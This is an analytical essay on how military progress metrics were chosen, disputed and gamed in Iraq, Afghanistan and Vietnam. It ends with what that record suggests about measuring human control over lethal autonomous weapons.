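Four days before the testimony, the Washington Post reported that the military's categories had "puzzled" senior intelligence officials. *More Evidence Raises Credibility Question About White House Report On Iraq* (2007), a post from the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, quotes the article, but the post had an obvious political purpose. A draft of the GAO report is better evidence of disagreement. According to IPS, the draft stated that US agencies "differ" on whether sectarian violence had fallen.

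Petraeus told Congress that two intelligence agencies, which he did not name, had reviewed his methods and judged his data the most accurate in Iraq. Their assessment is compatible with the other officials' doubts, because an agency could trust MNF-I's record of who had died and still question how it had categorized the deaths.

The most damaging accusation was that analysts counted a bullet through the back of the head as sectarian and one through the front as criminal. *Fact-checking Petraus* (2007) quotes an unnamed intelligence official who said this. Petraeus held up the three-page methodology at the National Press Club and called the claim untrue. The accusation was wrong about the written rules, which refer to civilians "shot anywhere in the head". Talking Points Memo found no rule about entry wounds in the document. An analyst could still have used an unwritten rule of thumb, but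 the only evidence for that is the anonymous remark.

The Pentagon also objected to GAO's conclusion before publication. It persuaded the auditors to raise two other ratings, on the readiness of Iraqi brigades and on safe havens, from "not met" to "partially met", but it failed to change their minds about sectarian violence. GAO's willingness to revise the other two ratings makes its refusal here more credible, although the Pentagon's detailed argument is in a classified report, so outsiders can't judge it. The rating depended on this dispute, because clear evidence of a decline in sectarian violence would have been enough for "partially met" even with the militias still in control.

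### The fall after the testimony

Over the next two months, it became clear that violence was falling. The Associated Press counted at least 1,023 civilian deaths in September and at least 875 in October, less than half its August figure. Long War Journal's *Violence in Iraq drops dramatically* (2007) reports that the Washington Post, which had published the sharpest doubts in September, wrote in October that a drop was "becoming hard to dispute". Figures for January 2008 published by CSIS (2008), another Washington research institute, also show a major drop, but they come from MNF-I.

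Civilian death counts that ignored motive also fell in 2007. Iraq Body Count, an independent project that records civilian deaths, excludes adults reported as starting deadly violence or serving in an armed force, so its researchers have to judge whether the victim was a civilian but not why he was killed. A separate Council on Foreign Relations analysis found that most of the available independent sources show civilian deaths rising until about the end of 2006 and falling during 2007. It calls the underlying data noisy because hospital officials and others who supplied them were under threat from militias.

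The timing of the decline is less certain. The Associated Press's figures show deaths falling by a sixth in the eight months before Petraeus testified and by half in the two months after. MNF-I's figures show that deaths had already fallen by nearly half when he testified. The later figures therefore support his claim that violence was falling, but not necessarily his claim about how far it had fallen by then.

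### Whether the surge caused it

The arrival of extra troops coincided with other changes. Time's *Lowering Expectations in Iraq* (2007) reported as early as March that Baghdad was calmer after Sadr had reined in his militia. Sunni tribes in Anbar province had turned against al-Qaeda in what became known as the Awakening, and Petraeus himself called the movement's spread probably the most significant development of the previous six months. Phebe Marr, an Iraq specialist, suggested a bleaker explanation to the Los Angeles Times, that Sunnis and Shia had moved apart, leaving fewer mixed areas where they could kill each other. The number of displaced people inside Iraq more than doubled between February and July, from about 499,000 to 1,128,000.

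Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro tested these explanations in *Testing the Surge* (2012). They used declassified records of local violence and 70 structured interviews with coalition veterans to examine whether violence fell faster after local Sunni fighters changed sides. They found little support for the idea that sectarian separation had ended the killing, and concluded that the decline in violence required both the surge and the Awakening. Earlier tribal revolts against al-Qaeda had failed, they argued, because there were too few American troops to protect the rebels.

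The study's incident records avoid the main weakness of the sectarian count because they did not require anyone to guess a killer's motive. But the records came from the coalition's own reporting, and people who had taken part in the surge had some reason to credit it. The study is more convincing as evidence against single-cause explanations than as proof of how much each of the two causes mattered.

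Later data could not show whether the sectarian category was the right choice, because that depended on the question being asked. A commander trying to stop a civil war between Sunnis and Shia had good reason to track the killings that drove it and leave out a feud between two Shia parties in Basra, but someone asking whether Iraqis were safer would want every death included. There is no evidence that MNF-I adopted the narrower definition to lower its numbers, which would have made it a form of gaming. Petraeus also presented total civilian deaths beside sectarian deaths, so members of Congress could see that the narrower figure had fallen further.

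## Afghan district control and the withdrawal of published data

Petraeus's critics could dispute his figures in 2007 because he had presented them in public. In Afghanistan a decade later, Resolute Support, the American-led NATO command, rated who controlled each district and let SIGAR publish the results. The command briefly withheld the ratings in January 2018 and stopped producing them after October of that year.

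### How a district got its rating

The command rated each of the 407 districts on a five-level scale, from insurgent control (1) to government control (5). SIGAR (2018) printed the criteria, which described each level for governance, security, infrastructure, the economy and communications, meaning whose messages reached the population. The descriptions for security and the economy are given below, slightly shortened.

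| Level | Security | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, government control | Afghan forces dominant, attacks rare and ineffective | Government collects taxes and pays wages with little interference |
| 4, government influence | Afghan forces dominate, but attacks are common | Government taxes and pays wages, insurgents also tax some areas |
| 3, contested | Both sides present in strength, neither dominates | Both sides tax effectively |
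| 2, insurgent influence | Afghan forces can do little, and the district may soon collapse | Insurgent taxation dominates |
| 1, insurgent control | No meaningful Afghan force | Insurgents control the economy, government supply routes closed |

This resembles the 1967 worksheet for South Vietnam's hamlets, but the command in Afghanistan had no formula for combining the factors. Commanders made a "subjective synthesis" and balanced the factors against what they knew of the area. Suppose a district has a working governor, government broadcasts that most people listen to, and Taliban taxes in a few villages, all of which fit level 4. Both sides also have strong forces there, and the main road keeps changing hands, which fits level 3. The rules would allow one officer to rate the district as under government influence and another to rate it as contested.

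Nobody outside the command could check that choice, because a district rating, unlike an American unit's readiness report, had no calculated grade to compare with the commander's. According to SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019), the command said in May 2017 that it was improving the method by making it more subjective and relying on its regional commanders' informed opinions. These officers had some stake in the ratings because they were helping the Afghan forces that defended the districts. With only about 17,000 troops in the country in early 2019, the mission must have depended heavily on Afghan reports for places its officers could not visit.

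### Three years of ratings

The published totals counted levels 4 and 5 as government control or influence and levels 1 and 2 as insurgent control or influence. The population series began in August 2016. All figures are percentages, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Date | Districts: government | Districts: contested | Districts: insurgent | People: government | People: contested | People: insurgent |
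|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2015 | 72 | 21 | 7 | – | – | – |
| Jan 2016 | 71 | 23 | 6 | – | – | – |
| May 2016 | 66 | 25 | 9 | – | – | – |
| Aug 2016 | 63 | 29 | 8 | 69 | 23 | 9 |
| Nov 2016 | 57 | 33 | 10 | 64 | 29 | 8 |
| Feb 2017 | 60 | 29 | 11 | 66 | 25 | 9 |
| May 2017 | 57 | 30 | 13 | 65 | 24 | 11 |
| Aug 2017 | 57 | 30 | 13 | 64 | 25 | 11 |
| Oct 2017 | 56 | 30 | 14 | 64 | 24 | 12 |
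| Oct 2018 | 54 | 34 | 12 | 64 | 26 | 11 |

The last row combines figures that TOLOnews, an Afghan broadcaster, and Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, took from SIGAR. In between, in January 2018, the government held 229 districts (56.3 per cent) and the insurgents held 59, according to Long War Journal's *Taliban control of Afghan districts remains unchanged despite increased US military pressure*.

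The government's share of districts fell by 15 percentage points in the first year of the series but by only about three between May 2017 and October 2018. The ratings steadied at about the time the command changed its method. The new method relied on officers' own judgment, and it could have hidden some changes because an officer may be slow to depart from last quarter's rating. The war may also have settled into a stalemate. American aircraft released 1,337 weapons in 2016, 4,361 in 2017 and 7,362 in 2018, which probably made it harder for the Taliban to take and hold ground. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

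Combining the levels also made the government look stronger than it was. By the published measure it had 227 districts in October 2017, but it fully controlled only 73, or 18 per cent of all districts. The other 154 were at level 4, where insurgent attacks could be common. The headline figure for secure hamlets in Vietnam had hidden a similar difference.

### One quarter counted three ways

The command reported the ratings for October 2017 by districts, people and land.

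| Unit | Government | Contested | Insurgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 407 districts | 55.8% | 30.0% | 14.3% |
| 32.5 million people | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| 643,000 square kilometres | 58.9% | 20.8% | 20.2% |

The shares differ because the districts varied so much in population and area. Herat city and Dishu, in Helmand province, each counted as one district, but Herat city had 496,000 people in 83 square kilometres and Dishu had 23,000 people in 9,118 square kilometres. Control of Dishu gave the insurgents 0.25 per cent of the districts and 1.4 per cent of the land, but 0.07 per cent of the people.

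Kabul accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the government's share of the population and its share of districts. The city was a single district of nearly 4.5 million people, about 14 per cent of Afghanistan's population. Without it, the government's share of the population falls from 64 per cent to between 58 and 59 per cent.

A general trying to protect people has good reason to count by population, while one worried about where the Taliban can train and move might prefer to count land. But the population figure was less precise than it looked, because the command assigned everyone in a district to that district's rating. Baghlan-e Jadid, whose police held the top American rating until 2009, appears in the October 2017 list as contested, with 212,000 people, though some of them may have lived in villages that one side held firmly.

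Officials could also use the population figures to describe the same quarter in different ways. In November 2017 the commander, General John Nicholson, told reporters that population control was roughly the same as in 2016. The government's share was 64 per cent in both November 2016 and October 2017, but SIGAR pointed out that Nicholson hadn't mentioned the insurgents' share, which had risen from 8 to 12 per cent.

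### An independent map

The Long War Journal, an American website on jihadist groups, had tracked the districts since the summer of 2015. It used press and government reports, Taliban claims and other sources, according to its *U.S. military ends reporting on security situation in Afghanistan's districts* (2019). Its *Afghanistan watchdog* compares the two counts for late July 2018.

| | Government | Contested | Taliban |
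|---|---|---|---|
| NATO command | 226 | 132 | 49 |
| Long War Journal | 145 | 199 | 52 |

The two counts differ by 81 districts for the government but by only three for the Taliban, although the command's 49 includes districts where the Taliban had influence without control. The command could put a district at level 4 even if attacks were common, and the website probably called many such districts contested. The website's figure of 145 falls between the 74 districts that the command said the government controlled that October and the 219 that it said the government controlled or influenced. Much of the gap may therefore come from different definitions rather than disagreement about the facts.

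Long War Journal was not a neutral judge. Its *Taliban controls or contests 40 percent of Afghan districts* (2017) had already argued that the command understated Taliban control. The website also had no troops on the ground and used Taliban claims. But unlike the command's officers, its staff gained nothing from reporting a high share of districts under government control.

Long War Journal's *Resolute Support invents new terms to obfuscate Taliban control* (2018) also accuses the command of using new labels to obscure Taliban control. In July 2018 the command began calling insurgent influence and control "insurgent activity" and "high insurgent activity", but kept the old labels for government districts. The new labels sounded milder although nothing had changed on the ground, as had happened when the worst grade for Afghan units was renamed in 2010.

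### The restriction of January 2018

In January 2018 the command told SIGAR not to publish the ratings for October 2017, although they were marked unclassified. SIGAR complained that it had never before been ordered to withhold unclassified information from a quarterly report, Stars and Stripes reported. A spokesman for American forces replied that SIGAR had labelled the population figures incorrectly. On 15 February the command told SIGAR that the restriction had been a mistake, which it later blamed on human error, according to the Long War Journal.

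There is some reason to believe the restriction was not meant to hide bad news. Nicholson had already given reporters the population shares in November, and an unclassified Pentagon report repeated them days later, so the restriction kept little secret. When the command lifted the restriction, it also declassified a detailed map and the rating of every district, which would have been unlikely if it had wanted to conceal the results.

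The command first attributed the restriction on the ratings to a mistake by SIGAR, then said the mistake was its own, and it reversed itself only after SIGAR and the press had protested. The ratings also showed the government's share of districts at its lowest since the series began and the insurgents' share at its highest. But the command had restricted many other figures on the Afghan forces a few months earlier, so an officer could have marked the ratings the same way out of habit. The public record can't show whether anyone decided to hide them.

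### The end of the ratings

The command last assessed district control on 22 October 2018. In a March 2019 letter, reported by VOA, it told SIGAR that it had dropped the ratings because they were "of limited decision-making value" to the commander. SIGAR made this public on 30 April. USAID OIG (2019), the inspector general's office of the US development agency, reported that the command had also stopped tracking the Afghan forces' progress on reform. The office called both assessments imperfect but among the few measures available.

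SIGAR accepted that the ratings had limitations but objected that no other unclassified figure from the command had consistently tracked changes on the ground. John Sopko, the special inspector general, told reporters that the Taliban, the Afghans and the American military all knew who held which district, and that only American taxpayers did not. He said, "Almost every metric for success or failure is now classified or non-existent."

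SIGAR turned to counts of violence instead, but outsiders sometimes disagreed with the command about those too. The United Nations recorded 1,015 civilians killed or injured by air strikes in 2018, while the command recorded 183. Measures had disappeared from civilian programmes too. Sopko told Congress in *U.S. Lessons Learned in Afghanistan* (2020) that the American strategy for the Afghan justice system had 27 performance measures in 2009 and none in 2013.

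### The 2012 attack figures

NATO's previous command in Afghanistan claimed that enemy attacks had fallen in 2012, then admitted in 2013 that they had not and that the claim was based on a data error. Soon afterwards it, too, stopped publishing its figures on attacks.

The correction is evidence that the error was honest, since it removed a sign of progress that officials had been citing. Ending the series is harder to defend, because the public lost the figures just after the command had corrected them. It was reasonable to object to counting attacks at all, since a fall could mean that the enemy was attacking less or that fewer NATO soldiers were on patrol to report attacks. The Pentagon later acknowledged that Afghan units did not always report attacks that caused no casualties. The command still kept counting, and in 2019 it gave SIGAR a total of 22,669 attacks for 2018, of which 10,990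 had killed or injured someone.

### Whether the ratings were useful

The command's best defence is that the district ratings had become useless because they were subjective, hardly changed and no longer matched its strategy. General Scott Miller, who had succeeded Nicholson, was seeking a political settlement, not trying to win back districts. The Pentagon told SIGAR that the ratings did not show whether its strategy was working, especially after the United States had appointed an envoy to negotiate with the Taliban.

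Other measures support the claim that the district ratings had become insensitive, because they show growing violence that the ratings did not reflect. Enemy attacks averaged 2,082 a month from November 2018 to January 2019, 19 per cent more than in the previous reporting period, and the United Nations counted a record 3,804 civilian deaths in 2018.

The complaint about subjectivity is weaker, because the command had made the ratings more subjective in 2017 and called this an improvement. It could have reversed that decision. When the hamlet advisers' grades in Vietnam proved too loose, the Pentagon redesigned the questions and continued the series.

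The command was also inconsistent about whether small changes mattered. In May 2018, Military Times' *Afghan insurgency and US casualties remain at highest level since 2015* (2018) quoted its spokesperson as saying that the latest figures showed "modest improvements to Afghan government control", a gain of two districts out of 407. In January 2019 the command cited the lack of change as evidence of a military stalemate, and said that both sides had to perceive a stalemate before they could reach a settlement. If so, the ratings could help a commander judge whether the Taliban were ready to negotiate.

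A spokesman for Miller told the Associated Press that the assessment was "redundant", in a remark reprinted by The New American. But the command told SIGAR that no other product or forum gave it district-level control data. Perhaps the spokesman meant that intelligence reports contained similar information. KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have A Key Data Point* notes that the command never explained why its commander would not need to know which side held which districts. That knowledge would probably matter more during peace talks, since a ceasefire has to settle where each side's forces may stay.

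The greatest difficulty for the defence is that in November 2017 Nicholson called population control the "most telling" metric in a counterinsurgency and set a goal of at least 80 per cent within two years. He also called expanding it the "key factor" in protecting voting rights, which he thought would make the government more credible. Miller was entitled to choose a different strategy and different measures, but Nicholson had used population control as the main test of the war, so it was still relevant to whether his strategy had failed.

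### Selective publication

The government's low share of districts in October 2018 is weaker evidence of selective publication than it seems. That share had been falling for most of three years, so it would have been near a record low whenever the command stopped releasing the figures. The command had also let SIGAR publish the steep fall of 2016.

Nicholson's deadline is better evidence. By October 2018 the government's share of the population was 63.5 per cent, slightly lower than when he set the goal, and about a year remained. If the command had kept rating districts, it would almost certainly have had to report in late 2019 that it had missed its own target by a wide margin. This gave it a motive to stop, but no public document shows that it acted on that motive, and the change of strategy could plausibly explain the decision too. Internal records of how Miller's staff used the ratings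 before ending them could help settle the question.

The command does not appear to have inflated the ratings to reach the target. In October 2017, 64 per cent of the population lived under government control or influence, and reaching 80 per cent required about 5.1 million more people, or two-thirds of everyone in contested districts. Regional commanders could have added many of them on paper by rating contested districts optimistically, and nobody could have proved them wrong. Instead, in one quarter of 2018, the command downgraded eight districts from government influence to contested.

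## Operations assessment doctrine after Vietnam and its critics

General Nicholson could make population control the main test of the war in Afghanistan, and General Miller could stop measuring it, because doctrine left such choices largely to the commander. Operations assessment is the military term for the formal staff process of judging whether a campaign is working. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history written for CNA, describes this process as swinging since Vietnam between numerical formulas and commanders' judgment. Jonathan Schroden, who later estimated the real size of the Afghan army, had worked on assessments in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the history partly covers his own work.

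### What replaced the body count

Defence leaders rejected the statistical methods of Vietnam, and for nearly two decades very little replaced them. Leaders turned their attention back to the Soviet Union. Since the two superpowers never fought each other, staffs had no campaign to assess and compared the strength of the two sides' forces instead. The Army's 1982 operations manual left assessment to the commander, who had to judge progress from subordinates' reports, surveillance and what he saw himself.

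Quantitative assessment returned in the 1990s with effects-based operations, which judged an attack by its consequences rather than the damage itself. Planners mapped the enemy as a system of connected parts, such as headquarters, power stations and bridges, and looked for the parts whose loss would have the greatest effect. If they understood the system, they could predict that effect and therefore measure it.

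Staffs used measures of performance, which record whether units are carrying out their tasks, and measures of effectiveness, which record progress toward the commander's objectives. If a brigade patrols a road so that farmers can reach a market, the number of patrols is a measure of performance and the number of farmers who arrive is a measure of effectiveness. Comparing the two tests the plan's assumption that patrols will make farmers feel safe enough to travel.

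| | More farmers reach the market | No more farmers reach the market |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade carries out its patrols | The plan may be working | The assumption may be wrong, or the plan needs more time |
| Brigade does not carry out its patrols | Something else brought the farmers back | Nobody has tested the plan |

Even the top left result is only encouraging, since a good harvest could also have brought the farmers out. The number of boat searches in Vietnam was a measure of performance with no accompanying measure of effectiveness, so the advisers could not see that the patrols were searching in the wrong places.

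*Effective Operational Assessment* (Michael, 2010), written by a Navy commander studying at the Naval War College, describes the doctrine of that time. Joint doctrine, which applies to all the services, required measures to be relevant, measurable, responsive and resourced, and preferred numbers because they were "less susceptible to subjective interpretation". Michael complained that joint doctrine said almost nothing about how to carry out an assessment. The Army's 2010 manual was more useful because it warned staffs not to measure things merely because they could, and advised them to combine numbers with qualitative evidence.

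By 2014 the Army and joint manuals on counterinsurgency covered assessment in more depth than before, and the services shared a manual of assessment techniques. Its 2020 edition, the Army's ATP 5-0.3, appears to be the latest detailed guidance for all of them. Practice may not have improved as much. *Military Assessment Fundamentals* (Moten, 2025), by an Army lieutenant colonel, calls it uneven and says that traditional methods, which focus largely on performance, often fail to show whether forces are doing the right things. The chapter *Putting It All Together* recommends mapping how resources lead to activities, then to immediate results, changes in behaviour and strategic effects. This makes a plan's assumptions easier to see, but each step adds an assumption that could be wrong.

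### The decline of effects-based assessment

In Iraq, staffs plotted indicators over time and sometimes weighted and averaged them into a single score. They also built a central database of military reports, which filled with duplicate and incorrect entries. A team at the corps headquarters published a cleaned version every week. According to Mushen and Schroden, that version appears to have been lost after the American withdrawal.

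In a 2008 memo, General James Mattis banned his command, which was responsible for putting effects-based operations into joint doctrine, from using the approach's main terms and concepts. He argued that enemies adapt and that war has too many variables to predict an action's effects scientifically. His argument is a strong objection to choosing actions by prediction but a weaker one to measuring results afterwards, because a brigade that cannot predict whether farmers will return can still count those who do. Mattis thought the approach useful for choosing targets, but his memo in effect ended it. Staffs in Afghanistan had no agreed replacement, and each new commander there changed the method.

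| Period | How the NATO command judged progress |
|---|---|
| Early 2009 | Weighted averages of many numerical measures |
| Stanley McChrystal, from mid-2009 | Mostly written judgments, with more weight on the opinions of field commanders |
| David Petraeus, from mid-2010 | Mostly numerical measures, shown on a red-to-green scale for each objective |
| John Allen, from September 2011 | Written answers to strategic questions, and ratings against described standards |

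The head of the command's assessment group said of the first system, "Our metrics suck." The command kept collecting many of the same figures under McChrystal, so analysts could still follow individual trends. But it used different methods for its overall assessments in 2009 and 2012, so analysts could not safely interpret a difference between them as a change in the war.

Averaging had a mathematical flaw too. *An Alternative Approach for Operational Assessment* (Zvijac 2012), another CNA paper, cites Stephen Downes-Martin's phrase "junk arithmetic" for attempts to reduce difficult problems to red, amber and green. If red scores 1, amber 2 and green 3, a district with one red and one green averages 2, the same as a district with two ambers. If the staff scores green as 4 because it is hard to reach, the first district moves ahead with an average of 2.5, although nothing has changed in either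 district. The colours rank the grades but do not measure the distance between them, so the result depends on the numbers the staff chooses.

### Connable and Schroden

Ben Connable, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, made the most thorough case against centralized metrics in *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012). As Mushen and Schroden summarize it, he argued that relying on quantitative analysis to gauge progress in counterinsurgency is fundamentally unsound because such wars are social conflicts. A number's meaning depends on local conditions, which differ from one valley to the next. Attacks might rise in one district because insurgents are winning and in another because troops have entered it for the first time. A headquarters that adds the two figures together loses the information needed to interpret them, and more data or faster computers would not restore it.

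Connable proposed contextual assessment, which builds up from the judgment of people who know each area. A battalion commander would explain why attacks had risen, and higher headquarters would use his account instead of a national total.

Schroden agreed that the metrics were often poor but put more of the blame on the institution. In a 2011 article subtitled "It's Not Just the Metrics", he argued that assessments fail partly because the military does not properly train the people who produce and use them. Commanders expected more than assessments could deliver and, when disappointed, stopped paying attention. Zvijac added that assessment teams then lacked staff and training, which made their next product worse and seemed to confirm that the teams were of little value.

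Some of the difficulty starts with the political leaders who set the military's aims. Zvijac writes that during the 2011 intervention in Libya, it was unclear whether the aim was to protect civilians or to remove the government, and each would have needed different measures of success. He suggested that staffs ask whether conditions are improving, for example whether the force has more information and more options, instead of measuring the distance to a fixed end state. That suits a war whose aims keep changing, but almost any headquarters could claim to have more information than last year, so a force could easily satisfy this measure while losing the war.

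Connable and Schroden disagree about whether better staffs could make numerical assessment work. If Connable is right, a well-trained headquarters with realistic expectations would still mislead itself with national totals. The best evidence against his view comes from Anbar province in Iraq, where Schroden helped the Marine-led command develop numerical measures. One was the ratio of attacks that coalition forces started to attacks that insurgents started, based on the theory that insurgents, who are usually weaker, depend on choosing when to fight. Another was the number of tips from civilians, who risked retaliation by giving them.

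Decision-makers at the command found these measures useful, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one of the people who designed them. The ratio could also distort troops' conduct, because patrolling less can raise it. If coalition forces start 60 attacks and insurgents start 40, the ratio is 1.5. If the troops then patrol less and the figures fall to 30 and 15, the ratio rises to 2, although the insurgents may be freer to move. Still, the Anbar case counts against rejecting numbers altogether. It supports Connable's point about place, since the staff calculated the ratio for one province whose conditions they knew.

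### Measures chosen to support a message

Mushen and Schroden found that some senior commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan chose measures that supported what they wanted to tell Washington. A commander's staff needs blunt assessments to plan. Politicians use assessments to decide whether to continue the war, so a commander who shows too little progress may lose their support. Reports to Washington therefore tended to be more optimistic than those the staff used.

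Leaving out unfavorable figures differs from entering false ones, because every figure in the report can be accurate. The history names no commander who did this and relies on the researchers' own observations, so it cannot show how common the practice was. Public cases do fit the description. Nicholson, for example, reported that the government's share of the Afghan population was steady but left out the insurgents' growing share.

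The selection of figures can also affect what happens in the field, because subordinates who see which ones their general shows Washington have a good idea which he wants to rise. Schroden (2016), in *Assessing War*, a review of the book of that title, writes from experience that people often overlook how much an assessment influences the units it covers. He thinks this influence can have the most disastrous consequences, because it can reward counterproductive actions.

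### Whether narratives are harder to shade

Replacing numbers with written judgments does not remove the incentive to look successful. A battalion commander who would inflate a body count could also write that local elders were becoming more cooperative, and that claim would be harder to disprove. An inspector can look for bodies, but to check the claim about the elders he would have to interview them and judge how cooperative they had been before. When the command in Afghanistan made its district ratings more subjective in 2017, it also made them harder for outsiders to check.

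Commanders may shade a narrative without meaning to. Mark Stout, a security scholar, argues in War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?* that generals see a war through their own optimistic intentions, which helps them get things done but impairs their judgment of the results. He proposes that experts outside the chain of command, including historians, former commanders and investigative journalists, judge instead. He thinks "Are we winning?" may have no factual answer, because it depends on what several opponents do next, so more data may only overwhelm the experts.

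Stout's experts would have less reason than a general to report progress. But he accepts that they may be unable to explain how they reached their conclusions. A politician who hears from one expert that the war is lost and from another that it is nearly won would then have no way to choose between them, and whoever appoints the experts could get the answer they wanted by picking people likely to give it.

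Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon office that analysed the Vietnam statistics, defended quantitative assessment. He admitted the statistics had defects but blamed the data and the analysis more than the method. His own reports combined body counts and hamlet grades with qualitative evidence to look for patterns. Other defenders maintain that the military has not yet found the right measures. They argue that the body count failed mainly because attrition was the wrong strategy, and that a better strategy would have produced a better measure.

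That defence explains too little. A useful assessment should show a commander when his strategy is wrong, and a measure derived entirely from the strategy can't do that. The body count could not show that attrition was failing, but the estimate of enemy strength could have if Westmoreland had let it rise.

The record may also make numerical assessment look worse than it is. Mushen and Schroden observe that leaders demand more assessment when progress is hard to see, and that interest in it dropped after violence in Iraq fell in 2008. The best-documented systems therefore come mostly from wars that were going badly, when no method was likely to produce the answer its audience wanted.

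### Five countermeasures

In a 2022 CNA paper on Goodhart's law, Stumborg and colleagues recommend measures of effectiveness wherever possible because they are harder to manipulate than measures of performance. They concede that some effects are impossible to define and quantify. Hamlet grades and district ratings suggest another limit, because they were attempts to measure effects and still depended on officers with a stake in the result. Giving up on measurement is also unrealistic. In *The lethality paradox*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues argue that measuring a force's lethality may be self-defeating but is still necessary.

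The paper also lists ways to make manipulation harder. It acknowledges that they burden projects already short of money and time, but does not estimate how much money or time each would take.

A count made by people outside the organization being measured can expose false entries. The main difficulty is access, since outsiders need transport, protection and people who will talk to them. In Vietnam, the Simulmatics students interviewed villagers but could not visit the most dangerous hamlets, and the CIA produced its own estimates of enemy strength. In Iraq, Associated Press reporters kept their own count of civilian deaths, and in Afghanistan, Long War Journal mapped district control. Outside data can also lose its independence, as happened when the CIA bargained with MACV until the two agreed on one figure. Nobody could negotiate away the Associated Press count in the same way, because it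 was already public.

Units cannot game a measure that nobody chooses until the operation is over. The closest example is the Newsweek reporter's comparison of captured weapons with reported dead, more than two years after Operation Speedy Express began. None of the commands described here seems to have made such checks routine. The checks come late, and in the Mekong Delta the warning came too late to protect anyone there. Records can also disappear in the meantime, as the cleaned Iraq database apparently did. Each check works best the first time, because commanders who learn that headquarters compares weapons with bodies can start collecting weapons to pass it. Stumborg and colleagues suggest collecting data secretly as another option, though officers who discovered this might trust their headquarters less.

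**Broad measurement.** Measuring every relevant part of a system leaves fewer parts that units can neglect unnoticed. The hamlet worksheet had 18 indicators, and the Afghan district ratings covered five subjects. Breadth makes it harder to distort conduct, because a unit that shifts its effort to one measure will do worse on another. It does much less to prevent false entries, since an officer can invent 18 answers almost as easily as one. Broad measurement also takes time that people may not have, as with the company commanders whose required training already exceeded the days available. Analysts can also receive more data than they can use. Stout reports that someone offered a colleague 47 terabytes of data on the Afghan war in 2009. Headquarters then tend to average the measures into one score, as the 1967 hamlet system did.

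If a headquarters can judge a unit on ten measures and draws two at random at the end of each month, a commander who neglects one has an 80 per cent chance of escaping notice in any month, but only about a 7 per cent chance over a whole year. None of the wars described here tried this. Afghan units went through four grading systems, but headquarters announced each one, so officers always knew what would count. Drawing measures at random also interrupts the trend data that commanders need. A headquarters could keep a few measures fixed and draw the rest, but it would still have to be able to collect all ten, and units would still have reason to favour the fixed ones.

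**Red-teaming.** Before adopting a measure, a headquarters can ask a group to find ways of cheating it. This probably needs the fewest resources of the five, since a few experienced officers can do it in a short time. Someone told to maximize boat searches off South Vietnam, for example, would soon have thought of going where the fishing boats were. The exercise can still mislead. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2004) divides professional wargames into ten elements, from the scenario to the players and the audience, and treats each as a possible source of failure. Officers from the headquarters that invented the measure, for example, might be reluctant to embarrass their own headquarters.

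No command described here appears to have tested how a measure could be gamed before using it. The Simulmatics researchers came closest in 1967, when they foresaw that pressure on advisers could distort the hamlet grades. But their remedy required changes to officers' efficiency reports, which they had no power to make.

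## What the record predicts for a mandated measure of human control over lethal force

The Simulmatics researchers could warn about the hamlet grades only after advisers had begun filling them in. No public law, directive or treaty orders commanders to report a measure of human control over lethal force, so there is still time to look for ways to game such a measure before it is used. Several rules do require human control, or something close to it, and a headquarters that had to prove it was complying would soon want a numerical measure.

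### Control and judgment

A person has control over a use of force only if he knows enough about the target and the weapon, actually weighs whether to attack, and can stop the attack. An operator who doesn't understand his screen may be able to press the stop button, but he won't know when he should. A well-informed commander may know that an attack should stop but be unable to stop it because his radio link to the weapon has failed.

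American policy refers to judgment instead. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to steer it by hand. A commander may therefore have exercised enough judgment by the time he launches a weapon that finds its own targets.

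A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of war and the function within a system. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who will decide. The government has a point, since a ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles has less time to deliberate than a pilot with one bomb and an hour to spare. But a standard that changes with every situation gives an inspector nothing to check. Anyone who turned it into a number would have to decide what the directive leaves open, and the units using the weapons would have reasons to argue for a low number.

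### What governments require now

The current directive, issued in January 2023, requires realistic testing, operator training, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for urgent military need. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, in a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary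 of a Washington Post report.

The Pentagon must already notify Congress of any waiver and, within 30 days, of changes to the directive. It must also send Congress an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. None of these requirements covers how much judgment anyone exercised in a particular operation. The closest thing to a metric is the number of waivers, which officials could keep low by granting ordinary approvals more readily.

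A defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June 2026 would add more requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists them, including operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The listed provisions do not include a score, though a headquarters could easily build one from them.

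Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty on certain conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), the December 2025 draft from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts, says that states "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that negotiators had deleted an earlier draft's call for the weapons' effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. Those qualities would have been easier for an inspector to test than context-appropriate judgement.

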